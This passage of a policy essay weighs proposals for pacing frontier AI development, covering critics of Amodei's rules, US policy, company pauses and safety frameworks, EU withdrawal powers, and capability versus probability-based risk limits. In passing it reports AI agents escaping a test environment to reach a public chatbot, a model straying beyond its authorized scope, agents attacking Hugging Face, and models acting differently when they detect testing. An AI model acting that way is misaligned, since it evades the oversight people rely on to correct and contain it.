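Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the industry could get dangerously close to full self-improvement under Amodei's rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably tell from tests what a model might do later, so companies could keep building dangerous systems with official approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts that a law could specify risk reports that companies couldn't game.

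Other critics think the rules would give too much power to regulators and the largest companies. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials in check. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a columnist argues that the evaluators would come from organizations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

A law could address part of this by barring evaluators who have such ties or by using government testers. Exempting smaller companies would limit how much the rules protect incumbents, although a small company would face the full burden once it caught up. The doubts about testing are harder to answer. If evaluators can't recognize a dangerous model, neither a short wait nor a right to block it will help much, and a broad pause looks more attractive.

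Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of the essay but doesn't trust Anthropic to support such a law. He wrote on social media that the company had supported only one federal bill, which Common Dreams identifies as an industry draft from October. That draft would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. This is the evidence-threshold view with a very high threshold. By the time a system that might escape its developers posed an imminent threat, it could easily be too late to block it.

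Amodei now says that a federal law should let states go further in most areas and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. His proposal therefore differs greatly from the October draft, and Anthropic's support for an actual bill would show which it prefers.

### The administration's case against restriction

President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." His administration has declined to pursue large-scale regulation because it fears that this would make the United States less able to compete with China. It believes that rapid development keeps the country ahead and that companies can police themselves, though Trump has said he is open to more guardrails.

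The administration's own measures follow this approach. Under an executive order of 2 June, the government asks developers for access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before a broader release, but Cravath (2026) notes that developers may refuse. In September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

The argument about China is a serious objection to freezing development in one country, and Amodei makes it too. Its force against a waiting period depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In the first row of the table above, a 90-day wait adds 45 days per model. If nothing slowed the Chinese companies, the lead would disappear after about four to eight models. The United States could therefore stay ahead through a few such waits, but to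 continue them indefinitely it would need another way to keep its lead, such as the export controls Amodei favors.

The case for self-policing is weaker because one company's voluntary promise doesn't protect anyone from its competitors. Amodei himself says nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely.

If the administration changed its mind about restricting AI, it would probably need a new law. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no existing federal statute explicitly mentions capability caps or the training of frontier models, and doubts that judges would accept emergency economic powers as a substitute.

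### Limits that companies set themselves

Companies can act much faster than Congress. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and some uses of its most capable models after an agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in its test environment. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

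Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that it let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, but it is some evidence that a short delay can improve security. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, though it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report.

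Many companies also publish safety frameworks, which say in advance what they will do when a model reaches a certain ability. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the lower "High" level, and also during development at the "Critical" level. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in the "Critical" category on 1 September 2026 and kept its full hacking abilities from the public.

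Under all of these limits, the company itself chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and decides when its safeguards are good enough. It can also change the rules. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Competition gives companies a reason to make such changes. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while its two main rivals were withholding some of their work.

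### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union is the exception because it already has the legal power to take a general-purpose model off the market. Under its AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" (large-scale risks that come with the most advanced abilities) have extra duties to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the developer can show otherwise.

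Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where it considers this "necessary and appropriate", without waiting for a disaster or proving that one is probable. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power may not cover a model that is not yet on the market. After the summer's attacks, the EU's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of a test.

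### Why the triggers are capabilities

Most of these limits depend on what a system can do or has already done, and none depends on a numerical probability of catastrophe. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to the computing used to train a model, which is a rough guide to the model's abilities that is available before anyone tests it.

Nuclear operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments, but Karnofsky (2024) thinks it could easily take decades to understand AI's risks that well. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he therefore supports "if-then commitments", under which a company promises certain safeguards if its model gains a certain ability. He compares them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves.

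Capabilities are also easier to agree on than probabilities. One expert may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%, but both can watch the same test and agree that a model broke into a well-defended network. This allows legislators to write the rule before the test is run, when nobody knows which company it will affect.

But an ability is only one part of a risk. Suppose two companies have models that can take over large networks. In each case there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone, or the model itself, will try this in a given year, and a 1 in 10 chance that a successful attack will become a catastrophe. The first company's safeguards fail to stop one attempt in 100, so its yearly risk is

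1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000

The second company's safeguards fail half the time, so its risk is 1 in 200. A rule based only on the ability would treat the two companies alike and give neither a reason to improve its safeguards. Amodei's thresholds avoid this, because regulators would block a more capable model only if its safety had not improved to match. He suggests no values for the thresholds, leaving them to a qualified agency.

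A capability trigger can also fail to activate, because testers may not find the right way to bring out an ability or a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The trigger does not account for how many companies reach it, so the combined risk can keep growing.

Choosing a threshold still requires a judgment about probability. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would set thresholds at the point where automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they want the government to prepare by measuring that automation before restricting anything. This is sensible, but "likely" and "severe" don't specify how probable or how serious the harm must be, which people disagree about.

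### What a numerical limit would require

A numerical limit would make those judgments explicit. One could start from Britain's workplace rules, which don't normally let an industry expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death in a year. Human extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying in a given year is at least as high as the probability of extinction that year.

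Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the British limit for tolerable risk. The AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, almost four times the limit. The British limit is for deaths that leave the rest of society intact, so there is a good case for a much stricter one for AI. The law would have to specify that stricter limit, the kinds of catastrophe it covers, and whether regulators should use the mean of the experts' estimates or something more cautious.

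Legislators would then have to divide the permitted risk among developers, as aviation regulators do among the systems in an aircraft. If the total permitted risk were 1 in 10,000 and five companies each released four models a year, each of the 20 models could carry a risk of only 1 in 200,000. A company that wanted to release more models would have to make each one safer.

Nobody could show by direct testing that a model's yearly risk of catastrophe was below 1 in 200,000. To be 95% confident, testers would need about 600,000 trials without a catastrophe, each as long and varied as a year of real use. They would instead have to estimate the likelihood of each step towards a catastrophe, such as how often a model attempts something forbidden and how often its safeguards catch it. Some of these steps happen often enough to measure, but successful attacks turn into catastrophes too rarely for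 testers to measure that chance.

A legislator could reasonably use capabilities as the legal trigger for now and require companies to publish a range for each step in the calculation. Outside evaluators could check the measurable steps, and the agency could lower a capability threshold if safeguards failed more often than the company had estimated. Companies would have to produce the evidence, but the decision would not rest on the final probability alone, which is too imprecise for that.
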